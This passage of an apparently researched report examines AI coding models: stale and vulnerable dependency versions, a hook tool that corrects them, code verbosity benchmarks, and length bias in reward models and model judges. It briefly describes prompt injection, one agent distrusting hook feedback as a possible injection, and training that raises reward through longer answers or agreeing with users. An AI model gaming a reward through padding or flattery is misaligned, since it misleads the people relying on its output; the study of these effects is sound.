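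A preference for older code explains only some of these failures. Among the programs that did not use the update, 42.1% left the call out and 16.4% used the old one. Many of the changes also introduced new functions, which have no old version to revert to. A model may simply be bad at using a function it has seen only in a description.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on tasks where either a current or a deprecated call would work. The best of the specially adapted models passed 26.8% of tasks when only current calls were accepted. Accepting deprecated calls as well raised its pass rate by 4.9 percentage points, so most of its failures had other causes.

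Newer models can still strongly favour an old interface. Google tested its Gemini models on 117 requests for programs that use the Gemini service, and failed any program that used one of its old software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for connecting to the service. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) reports that, without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed 6.8% of the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With a short guide to the current SDK and access to the documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The model could write the new code, but usually did not without help.

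These results are for one company's rapidly changing product, so they are weak evidence about a stable library such as NumPy. Part of the gap comes from the time it takes to build a model. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a Google developer put the delay between freezing the training data and releasing the model at six to twelve months.

### Versions recalled from memory

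A model that writes a version number from memory has the same problem in a simpler form. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. The models were told to write a version number beside each library they imported.

The answers clustered on a few releases. Version 1.24.3 made up 43% of the version numbers given for NumPy, and 3.14.0 made up 73% of those for Django REST framework, a package for building web services. Depending on the model, the median release came out 9 to 31 months before the training data ended. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to older releases having had time to appear in many more tutorials and configuration files than releases that came out just before the data ended.

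The two extremes of this range are unreliable because the researchers relied on asking those two models when their training data ended. They did not have to do this for GPT-5.4, and its gap of about 16 months is still long enough to support their explanation.

The old versions often failed to install, especially on newer releases of Python. Under Python 3.10, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs passed an installation and type check, but only 34% did under Python 3.12. Python 3.12 removed a component that many older packages need during installation. A programmer using an older release might never notice the problem.

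When the researchers supplied recent versions in the prompt, programs usually installed, and many more passed their tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 18% to 52%.

### Agents that can look up the latest release

Coding agents can avoid the problem by checking a package registry, the online catalogue from which programmers download libraries. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often agents do this without being told to. It looked for stale dependencies, meaning declared versions of outside packages that don't resolve to the latest release. For example, "requests==2.31.0" is stale if 2.34.2 is out, but "requests>=2.31.0" is not, because it allows the newer release.

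The researchers wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each task described a feature that called for one of the ecosystem's most-downloaded packages, without naming a dependency. One asked for a Python project that does heavy calculations with arrays, which suggests NumPy. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. The researchers left out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package.

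They then repeated the experiment with YUL, a program that checks every dependency before the agent can save it. YUL runs as a hook, a command that the agent's software executes automatically at a fixed point. When the agent tries to write a version number or run an installation command that includes one, YUL looks up the latest release. If the version is stale or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the action and returns a message that describes the problem and, for a stale version, gives the release to use. YUL checks the agent's next attempt in the same way.

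| Ecosystem | Opus: stale without YUL | Opus: corrected by YUL | DeepSeek: stale without YUL | DeepSeek: corrected by YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 22 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1 of 1 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | none stale | 0 of 8 | none stale |
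| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | none stale | 0 of 23 | none stale |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 39 of 42 (93%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks such as testing. Excluding it lowers the share of stale runs to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no package command to look up a release, and both agents wrote version labels from memory. A typical label was version 4 of the action that downloads a project's code, when the latest release was 7.0.1.

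In Go, Rust, JavaScript and Python, the agents usually ran a command such as "go get" or "cargo add", which finds the latest release. Some of the Python runs also passed because the agent wrote an open-ended version range. The Python results contrast sharply with those of Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose models had to give exact version numbers without looking them up. The two studies tested different models, but the comparison suggests that a model's outdated memory matters much less when its tools supply the version.

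For Maven packages, Opus consulted the official registry in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in only 14. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek relied on memory and wrote version 5.11.4 of a testing library when 6.1.3 was current. Looking up a version didn't always help, because DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index.

Sometimes an agent chose an old version on purpose. Both agents used an older release of a Go package because later ones required a newer version of Go than the machine had. In another task, the project had to work with Java 7, and both usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language that still supported it. These choices count as stale, but the older version was probably the best choice. DeepSeek had a weaker reason in another run, where it found the latest release of a database connector but kept an older one "for predictability".

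YUL can't distinguish a deliberate choice of an old version from one based on outdated memory, so some of its corrections may have made the result worse. In one Opus run, the agent kept the old version for compatibility. In two others, it declared the dependency in a part of the file that YUL did not read.

DeepSeek's two uncorrected runs had a different cause. YUL recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek sometimes suspected a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker hides in text the model reads. In one case it reasoned that version 7 of an action did not exist. Opus did not raise this suspicion, perhaps because Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode presented the same message as an error from the tool that writes files.

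Because all the tasks came from the most-downloaded packages, the results may not hold for obscure ones. Packages with many users also have many old version numbers in the training text. An agent might look up an unfamiliar package more often, or it might guess. The latest release is not always safe either. In the data of Wang, Wu and colleagues, the latest Django release, 6.0.1, already had a known vulnerability.

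### Insecure code with many copies

Before language models, insecure code from Stack Overflow was common in finished software. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, compared security-related snippets from the site with 1.3 million Android apps. They found matches in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of the apps with matches contained at least one insecure snippet.

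One snippet appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 apps with insecure code. It turns off the check of a server's identity, so an attacker can intercept the connection. Most of the apps matched code from questions rather than answers, so votes for answers can't explain the whole problem. The matches also don't prove that the developers copied from Stack Overflow, since they and the people who posted the code there could have used another source.

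Insecure snippets with more votes and views appeared in more apps. Snippets with a security warning in the comments also appeared in more apps, perhaps because well-known code gets both more warnings and more copies. As with the byte-count function, the code spread without the warning.

Whether voters prefer insecure answers is less clear. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) examined answers with Java security code that appeared more than once on the site. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and about twice as many views. In the earlier Android study, insecure answers scored slightly lower than secure ones, 4.4 compared with 4.8. The samples differ, and the later study covered only duplicated code, which may explain the contrast. Neither study suggests that a high score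 is a reliable sign of security, and in the later one 45% of the accepted answers were insecure.

Selecting training text by votes can therefore keep insecure answers, and file-level deduplication may leave many of their copies.

### Which flaws come from popular code

A flaw in generated code may resemble one on Stack Overflow without coming from there. *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (Zhong and Wang, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java APIs, and 62% of the code the model wrote misused an API in ways that could, for example, leak resources or crash a program. This figure is historical, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4 learned the faults from popular answers.

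*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing where flaws come from. The researchers collected 16,899 bugs from Java projects that a programmer had later fixed by changing one statement. They gave models the code up to each bug and compared the statement the model wrote next with both the bug and the fix. Most completions matched neither, but Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and similar models reproduced the bug up to twice as often as the fix.

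The models trained on public code, so they may have memorised some of these bugs. But the test only used places where a person had already made a mistake, and a model that predicts what people write could make the same mistake there without having read that project. A bug in a single project is also not popular by any of the three measures.

The version numbers in the study by Wang, Wu and colleagues are stronger evidence that current models' insecure answers come from popular code. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of programs used at least one library version with an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws. The ten models often specified the same vulnerable versions, which were also widely used. Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were disclosed before the model's training data ended, so the models' age does not fully explain why they used these versions.

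These percentages overstate how often the models chose a vulnerable version. When a model gave no version, the researchers counted the latest release. The most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, with 400 uses, but most of these must have been mentions without a version, since several models' training data ended long before that release. GPT-5.4's figure of 46.2% is less affected by this, because the model gave a version 95% of the time. The percentages are also higher because the study covered only libraries with at least one recorded flaw.

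Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws had almost no effect. GPT-5.4's share of affected programs fell from 46.2% to 44.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the prompt included safer versions, the shares fell to 10.9% and 15.0%. A model may fail to connect a version number with a report of its flaw when it writes an import, even if both were in its training data.

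The popularity of a release does not explain other errors in the same experiment. The models gave about 11% of the libraries a version that the researchers could not find in the registry, usually because it had never existed. A frequent example was version 4.8.0 of the Python package for OpenCV, an image-processing library. The real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74, so the models seem to have applied a common numbering pattern where it didn't fit. MiniMax-M2.5 also wrote many programs with invalid syntax when it had to add version comments.

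### Fewer new questions

Stack Overflow now receives fewer questions that could prompt newer answers. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) reports 674,425 questions in the five months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 578,115 in the five months after, a fall of 14%. The two periods cover different seasons, and earlier research had already found a decline in answers, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole drop.

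The fall since then has been much larger. Wang, Wu and colleagues report more than 180,000 questions a month in 2020, but at most 18,239 in any month of 2025. Even a full year at that monthly rate would add fewer than 220,000 questions, less than 1% of the 24.2 million on the site in January 2026. The average age of the site's questions therefore rises by nearly a year every year.

The answers probably age in a similar way, since most new answers respond to new questions. People can still edit old answers, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that users seldom do, even when an answer is obsolete. With fewer visitors asking for help, fewer people may also notice an outdated call.

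The decline is uneven. Da Silva and colleagues found no significant drop for some topics in the months after ChatGPT's release. Models can also learn new calls from documentation, release notes and public code. Those sources will probably show how to use a function introduced in 2026 long before Stack Overflow has an answer with many votes.

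## How much longer generated code is than it needs to be

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of research on the quality of generated code, reports a recurring finding that models write more code than necessary. This is harder to check than an old version number, which a programmer can compare with a list of releases, because no list gives the shortest good solution to a task. People who complain about verbosity may mean long explanations around the code, code with more lines than the task needs, or code that is short but needlessly complicated. Here, verbosity means only code that a programmer could remove or shorten without changing the program's required behaviour.

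### A function with 15 lines too many

A programmer asked a leading model for a routine change to a work project, and the model wrote just over 200 lines of code. They included a 24-line function that turned any text from a user into a safe value for an HTTP header, one of the labelled fields sent with a web page or request. The function removed unprintable characters, replaced slashes with underscores, and wrote other special characters as a percent sign followed by a two-digit code. A helper added a leading zero to any one-digit code. But only unprintable characters have one-digit codes, and the function had already removed those, so the helper never changed anything.

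The tests passed, and the programmer accepted the code. The flaw was found only because the project required its tests to run every statement, and no test could reach the statement that added the zero. The programmer then used an existing library function for the encoding, which reduced the 24 lines to nine.

The 15 lines saved are 63% of the function but only about 8% of the whole change, so the estimate of excess length depends on which of the two is measured. The 8% is a minimum, because the programmer didn't try to shorten the rest of the change. This function may also have more unnecessary code than average, since it was noticed because of a failed check.

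Counting lines would miss some of the problem. If the model had packed the same steps, including the useless zero, into nine dense lines, the function would have been short but still needlessly complicated. Lundblad's byte-count function is also short, but the teacher's students would have to figure out the logarithm in it. A long explanation above nine clear lines takes time to read, but nobody has to maintain it as part of the program.

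### Measuring redundant code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured how code changes when coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. They wrote 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in total. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation.

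One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches for patterns in code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has to rework it when the other languages are added. The requirements describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests. The agents wrote all their solutions in Python.

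The formula for verbosity is

verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ cloned lines| / all lines

Flagged lines match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, and cloned lines have the same structure as other lines in the program. The sign ∪ means that a line in both groups counts once. Take this ten-line program:

```python
def total_kb(files):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(files)):
        total = total + files[i].size
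    return total / 1000

def total_mb(files):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(files)):
        total = total + files[i].size
    return total / 1_000_000
```

Suppose a rule flags the two lines that start with "for", because Python can go through a list without index numbers. Suppose also that the clone detector marks the three middle lines of each function. That makes two flagged lines and six cloned ones, but both flagged lines are also clones, so the verbosity is 6/10 = 0.6. This version does the same work and scores zero:

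```python
def total(files, unit):
    return sum(f.size for f in files) / unit
```

The program's score was 60%, but it shrank by 80%, so the score is not the share of lines that a programmer could delete. The score can also overstate that share, because the formula counts every copy of a cloned passage, including the one that has to stay, and many flagged lines need a small rewrite rather than removal.

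Orlanski and colleagues measured complicated code separately, as "structural erosion". They started from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one. Each function f gets a weight:

weight(f) = complexity(f) × √lines(f)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. A 25-line function with a complexity of 12 has a weight of 12 × 5 = 60. Four other 25-line functions with a complexity of 3 have a weight of 15 each. A program with these five functions has an erosion of 60/120 = 0.5, even if it has no redundant lines.

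### Agents and human projects

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. No agent completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints. Average verbosity ranged from 0.32 for GPT 5.5 to 0.51 for Kimi K2.6. Newer models were not always less verbose. Verbosity fell from 0.50 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.32 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.7.

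Verbosity increased in 75.5% of trajectories, where a trajectory is one agent's path through the checkpoints of one problem. Nearly all of the increase came from copying. Duplicated structure grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%.

For example, the main function in one of Opus 4.7's programs grew from 38 lines at the first checkpoint to 240 at the eighth. At first it used a standard Python module to read the options a user types. The model later replaced the module with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, one for the form "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin". It never wrote a shared function for these branches.

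Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. The latest versions had an average verbosity of 0.19, while the agents' code averaged 0.44, or 2.3 times as much. Only 18 projects exceeded the agents' average. Popularity made little difference, since projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.21 and those with at least 10,000 averaged 0.19.

Human projects also became more verbose over time. Of the 378 with at least five sampled versions, 68% ended with a higher score than they started with. The increase was 0.0022 per version, compared with 0.0144 per checkpoint for the agents. The difference in scores between agents and humans is better evidence than the difference in growth rates, because the rates are hard to compare. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature, while the researchers picked the human versions at random from each project's history,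 so the change between two of them could be tiny or the work of several years.

Even the level depends on the rules. Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the rules may miss bad habits more common among people. Some rules also cover trivial matters, such as writing "a < b and b < c" where Python accepts "a < b < c", which is a few characters shorter but saves no lines.

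Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the research, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that uses a longer list of rules and gives different scores. GPT 5.5 has a verbosity of 0.27 there and Opus 4.5 has 0.30, compared with 0.32 and 0.43 in the paper, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03. Adding rules can only flag more lines, so the method must also have changed in some other way to produce lower scores. The leaderboard gives no score for human projects, so it is unclear whether the factor of 2.3 would hold under its method.

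The leaderboard also reports the two parts of the formula separately. For GPT 5.5, the rules flag 24.9% of lines, and 4.7% are clones. Small wasteful patterns therefore account for most of the verbosity at any one time, although copying accounts for most of its growth. Snorkel AI lists newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on other benchmarks but not on this one.

### Asking for clean code from the start

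The agents in the main experiment had instructions to satisfy the specification and nothing more. Orlanski and colleagues repeated the experiment for three OpenAI models with two other prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, variables used only once, trivial wrappers and heavy nesting. The "plan-first" prompt had a similar list and added instructions to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy it up.

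| Model | Prompt | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plan-first | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
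| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan-first | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt lowered verbosity by 27 to 34%. With it, GPT 5.5 scored 0.21 for verbosity, close to the human average of 0.19, and its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34. Much of the agents' verbosity is therefore a default they can avoid when asked. The result probably overstates the prompt's effect, though, because the prompt's list of things to avoid overlaps with the patterns that the rules count.

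Neither prompt did much to slow the growth. The scores still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. This makes sense if the growth comes from copying, since neither prompt mentioned duplicated code.

The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The share of checkpoints passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. GPT 5.5 had the largest drop. It passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints without either prompt, 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with the plan-first prompt.

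The scoring may exaggerate these losses. A checkpoint counts as passed only if the program also passes the tests from all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can fail a whole series. When Orlanski and colleagues left out the earlier tests, GPT 5.4 did slightly better with the new prompts than without them, while the other two models still did worse. Both prompts discourage extra checks, which may contribute to the losses because some of the hidden tests cover errors that such checks would catch.

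### When the model's code is shorter

Other studies have found that models write less code than people do. The largest, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), collected 787,562 functions from open-source projects. It gave models each function's name, parameters and the programmer's description of it, then compared the code they wrote with the original. The table shows averages per function.

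| Language | Lines, human | Lines, models | Complexity, human | Complexity, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The models' functions are probably shorter because they do less. Improta and colleagues think the functions leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The descriptions averaged only about 25 tokens in Python and Java and 39 in C, too few to mention everything the original function did. Code that skips part of the work is shorter without being less verbose. The researchers analysed the code without running it, so they can't say how often the short version would have been enough.

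The age of the models matters too. Most of the Python and Java code came from GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the last two could output at most 512 tokens. When Improta and colleagues gave 2,000 of the same tasks to gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model, it wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5.

The amount of excess code probably depends most on the size of the task. An agent that builds a program over eight checkpoints has far more opportunity to repeat itself than a model that fills in one function with a fixed name. People who write whole programs also produce more code with a model's help. In the experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programs averaged 75.2 lines with a model and 45.6 without one. Average function length did not differ significantly, so the assisted programs mainly had more functions. The assisted programs also worked better, so some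 of the extra lines were probably useful.

### Claims about maintainability

Some studies report that models' code is easier to maintain than human code. They often rely on the maintainability index, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give as

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln S

Here V is the code's volume, which depends on how many symbols it contains and how varied they are. C is its cyclomatic complexity and S is its number of lines. A higher index is supposed to mean the code is easier to maintain, but all three terms lower the index as code gets larger. Halving both V and S raises the index by 21.4 × ln 2, or about 14.8 points. On the common version of the index that runs from 0 to 100, this is 8.7 points.

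In the study by Improta and colleagues, the models scored 7.9 points higher than people in Python, 6.9 in Java and 10.2 in C. The models' functions were about half as long as people's, which alone can account for nearly all of the lead. Improta and colleagues warn against treating the lead as a sign of quality.

*SWE-CI* (2026), by contrast, tested 20 models on maintaining existing projects and found that, on the problems they solved, the models changed fewer lines than the human developers had. All 20 still scored worse than the human code on the maintainability index, though 15 scored better on Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and untidy style. The paper concludes that models write code that looks clean but is complicated underneath, and that people use their extra lines to organise the program. This is the best evidence that models write short but needlessly complex code, although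 the number of changed lines is not the length of the finished code.

The programming language can also reverse the result. Xu and colleagues gave models 200 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and compared the models' programs with ones people submitted before 2020. In Python, every model wrote more complex code than people did. In C and C++, every model except Gemma 3 27B wrote less complex code. Xu and colleagues suggest that models are more used to solving such problems in C++. Another possibility is that contest programmers who choose Python write unusually compact code, which would make the models look worse.

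The Python result contradicts that of Improta and colleagues, who found that models wrote simpler Python than people did. A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, so a model can't simplify its code by leaving things out, as it can when given only a brief description.

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, the time needed to fix known faults, as estimated by a program called SonarQube. On introductory problems, the estimate averaged 3.75 minutes for GPT-4o's code and 7.20 minutes for human code. On competition problems the gap was smaller, at 6.14 minutes against 6.95. But on the introductory problems, the odds of a "code smell", a sign of poor structure such as an unused import, were 3.57 times as high for GPT-4o. When the researchers ran 15 of GPT-4o's solutions, only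 53% passed, so even code that seems to need little tidying has to be tested.

The models of 2026 write single functions that are about as readable as human ones. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3, on 2,735 Python tasks. The code was scored by a program that agreed with human judgements of readability 77.5% of the time. The models' code scored higher than the human version in 57% of comparisons for functions from public projects and in 51% for LeetCode problems. The human version of each LeetCode problem was the solution with the most up-votes, so the models did about as well as the popular answer.

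Human and model code can have similar averages but different faults. Ye and colleagues read 1,000 pairs of human and model solutions and noted what was wrong with the less readable one in each. The less readable human solutions typically lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. Those from models were often too complicated or had comments that repeated what the code made clear. Both faults are small in a function of 20 lines, but a program with hundreds of such functions would take noticeably longer to read.

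### Long answers around the code

A model can also write a page of text around a few lines of good code. In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with the accepted human answers. They judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers to be wordier than the human ones and found incorrect information in 52%. The answers came from GPT-3.5, so these figures are out of date.

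Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to compare answers. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. Some said they liked how thorough and well written ChatGPT's answers were, even when the answers were wrong.

Answers from newer models are still long. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design digital circuits, and had one of four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5) answer each. Nineteen engineers compared the models' answers with the accepted ones.

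| Judgement | Accepted answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant solutions | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Unnecessary background or summaries | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| More readable of the two | 35.1% | 58.3% |

An answer counted as redundant if its main part contained repeated, overlapping or irrelevant solutions. The engineers still found the models' answers more readable. Only about half of the models' answers fully covered the accepted answer, though an accepted answer isn't necessarily the best.

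The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced their judgements in either direction. Only one engineer judged each question, but a second person repeated some of the judgements and agreed in about 92% of cases. The gaps in the first two rows are too large for occasional disagreements to explain.

A redundant answer can help when the question leaves out something important, because the reader can choose among the alternatives. But the Stack Overflow questions usually described a specific problem, and one solution had been enough for the person who asked.

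Much of the extra text was also easy to remove. Hu and colleagues had several copies of a model debate which solutions to keep and then trim the rest of the answer. This cut the number of solutions by 37% and the surrounding text by 31%, and the shorter answers covered the accepted ones at least as well as the originals did.

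## Why training produces more code than the task needs

A model may write too much because the popular sources it learned from are long. Post-training could also lengthen its code, even if every popular answer were short. These possible causes would produce different kinds of excess, such as unused options, long explanations, pointless checks or repeated code, so the kind of excess helps to identify the cause.

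### Code written for every reader

A popular answer has to work for strangers with different needs. Some people who want readable byte counts need units of 1000, others need 1024, and a few will pass in a negative number. A function that handles all of these cases helps more visitors, so it can collect more votes. Tutorials also have to work for many readers, so they include the imports and setup code anyone would need to run the example, and they often show two or three ways to do the same thing.

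A single project rarely needs all of this. If the teacher's course uses one kind of unit and never has a negative count, the extra option and check only give the students more to read. A model trained on code written for general readers would tend to include them anyway.

However, popular answers can also be very short. Lundblad's function is one example, and many well-known answers are a single library call. It is unclear how common such one-liners are among top-voted answers. *From Query to Usable Code* (2016) has the nearest count, from a random sample of 50 runnable Python snippets on Stack Overflow that excluded single words and ignored votes. Of the 21 snippets that answered the question, 19 had several lines. Only two of the 20 one-line snippets answered it, but many of the others were probably fragments quoted in the middle of an explanation.

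Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow*, collected 59,398 answers to popular questions about Android and calculated each answer's share of the total vote score on its page. The rank correlation between this share and the number of code blocks in the answer was 0.26. For the number of words it was 0.19, which means that ranking answers by length accounts for less than 4% of the variation in their ranking by share. The answerer's reputation (0.41) and the delay before answering (−0.50) had much stronger correlations with the share.

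Longer answers therefore do slightly better, but we can infer little from this about verbose code, because Obaidi and colleagues counted blocks of code, not the lines inside them. Three blocks could be three alternative solutions, as the argument from popular sources predicts, or one short solution with text in between. Popular answers may also get longer because more people edit them.

The result is stronger for copying, as the answers developers reuse tend to contain longer code. In *How Do Developers Reuse StackOverflow Answers in Their GitHub Projects?*, Chen, Zhao and Meng (2023) compared 186 answers that Java developers had reused with 2,137 unused answers to the same questions. They ranked the answers to each question by code length on a scale from 0 to 100. The median rank was about 74 for reused answers and 47 for unused ones.

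Part of this gap probably exists because Chen and colleagues found copies mainly with a program that required at least 18 matching tokens, which could easily miss a one-liner. Developers changed the code in 85% of reuse cases and copied it exactly in 9%. The GitHub code used to train models therefore includes many versions that someone has already adapted to a particular project.

*Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that code length was one of the features that best distinguished accepted answers from the rest, while votes did not help distinguish them.

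Imitation is unlikely to be the main reason models write verbose programs, even if popular answers are somewhat longer than average. Orlanski and colleagues found far more redundant code in agents' programs than in human projects, and projects with many stars had no more of it than obscure ones. GPT-3.5 also learned from public code, yet it wrote shorter functions than people did. If newer models write more code, something other than popular sources must have changed.

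### Raters and reward models that prefer length

RLHF can lengthen answers through length bias. People comparing two answers often choose the longer one, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to associate length with quality. Training can then raise the reward by making answers longer, which is easier than making them better.

The formula for the best model under RLHF shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two answers are equally useful and equally likely at first, but the longer one receives an extra reward d. Training multiplies its odds by

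exp(d/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If d is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The longer answer then appears 88% of the time instead of 50%.

*Beyond Passing Tests* describes an early test of this mechanism, in which Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in reward during RLHF. They traced the problem to the reward models. Longer responses are still over-represented among the preferred answers in preference data sets, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

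Developers have tried to correct for length by balancing the training pairs so that the longer answer doesn't win too often, or by splitting the reward model's output into one part for length and another for quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which both methods weakened the link between length and reward. But the corrected reward models predicted people's preferences less accurately overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Some of the preference for length is therefore reasonable, and a correction can remove this part along with the bias.

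Reward models rely on several superficial features at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers suppress one of these features, training puts more pressure on the others. For example, a model that no longer earns reward for long answers might instead earn it by agreeing with the user.

This evidence concerns text in general, so length bias is a good explanation for the long answers that Hu and colleagues studied, but a weaker one for redundant code. Even for text, the strength of the bias varies. Wang and colleagues' reward models relied less on length when they were larger and had been trained for longer.

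*CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model for programs and compares its scores with the results of running them. In 347 groups of attempts, the highest-scoring program failed its tests. The code in these programs was 28% longer than in the highest-scoring programs that passed. In another 166 groups, the lowest-scoring program was correct, and these responses were half as long as the lowest-scoring ones that failed.

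The paper concludes that the reward model uses length as a sign of quality and undervalues short solutions. Problem difficulty could explain some of this, however. Hard problems usually need longer programs, and models fail them more often, so failures would tend to be longer even if the reward model ignored length. A fairer test would compare a short and a long correct solution to the same problem.

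### What model judges prefer in code

Developers also use language models as judges, to compare models and sometimes to provide rewards in training. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether useless code influences such judges. They added unused functions to correct and incorrect solutions that people had submitted to programming contests, then asked the judges whether each program was correct.

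Moon and colleagues found that adding one unused function had no consistent effect across six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then added more unused functions to Python programs and gave the modified programs to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

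The extra code made the judge more lenient towards both good and bad programs. If developers used such a judge as a reward, training could favour code that does nothing. But the eight added functions made the programs more than five times as long, far more padding than models normally produce. These judges are also several generations old now.

Newer evidence suggests that judges prefer long explanations more consistently than long code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges pairs of answers that developers had already chosen between. There were about 500 pairs each for code completion, editing and chat. In chat, judges gave more weight to explanations than developers did, and developers preferred shorter ones.

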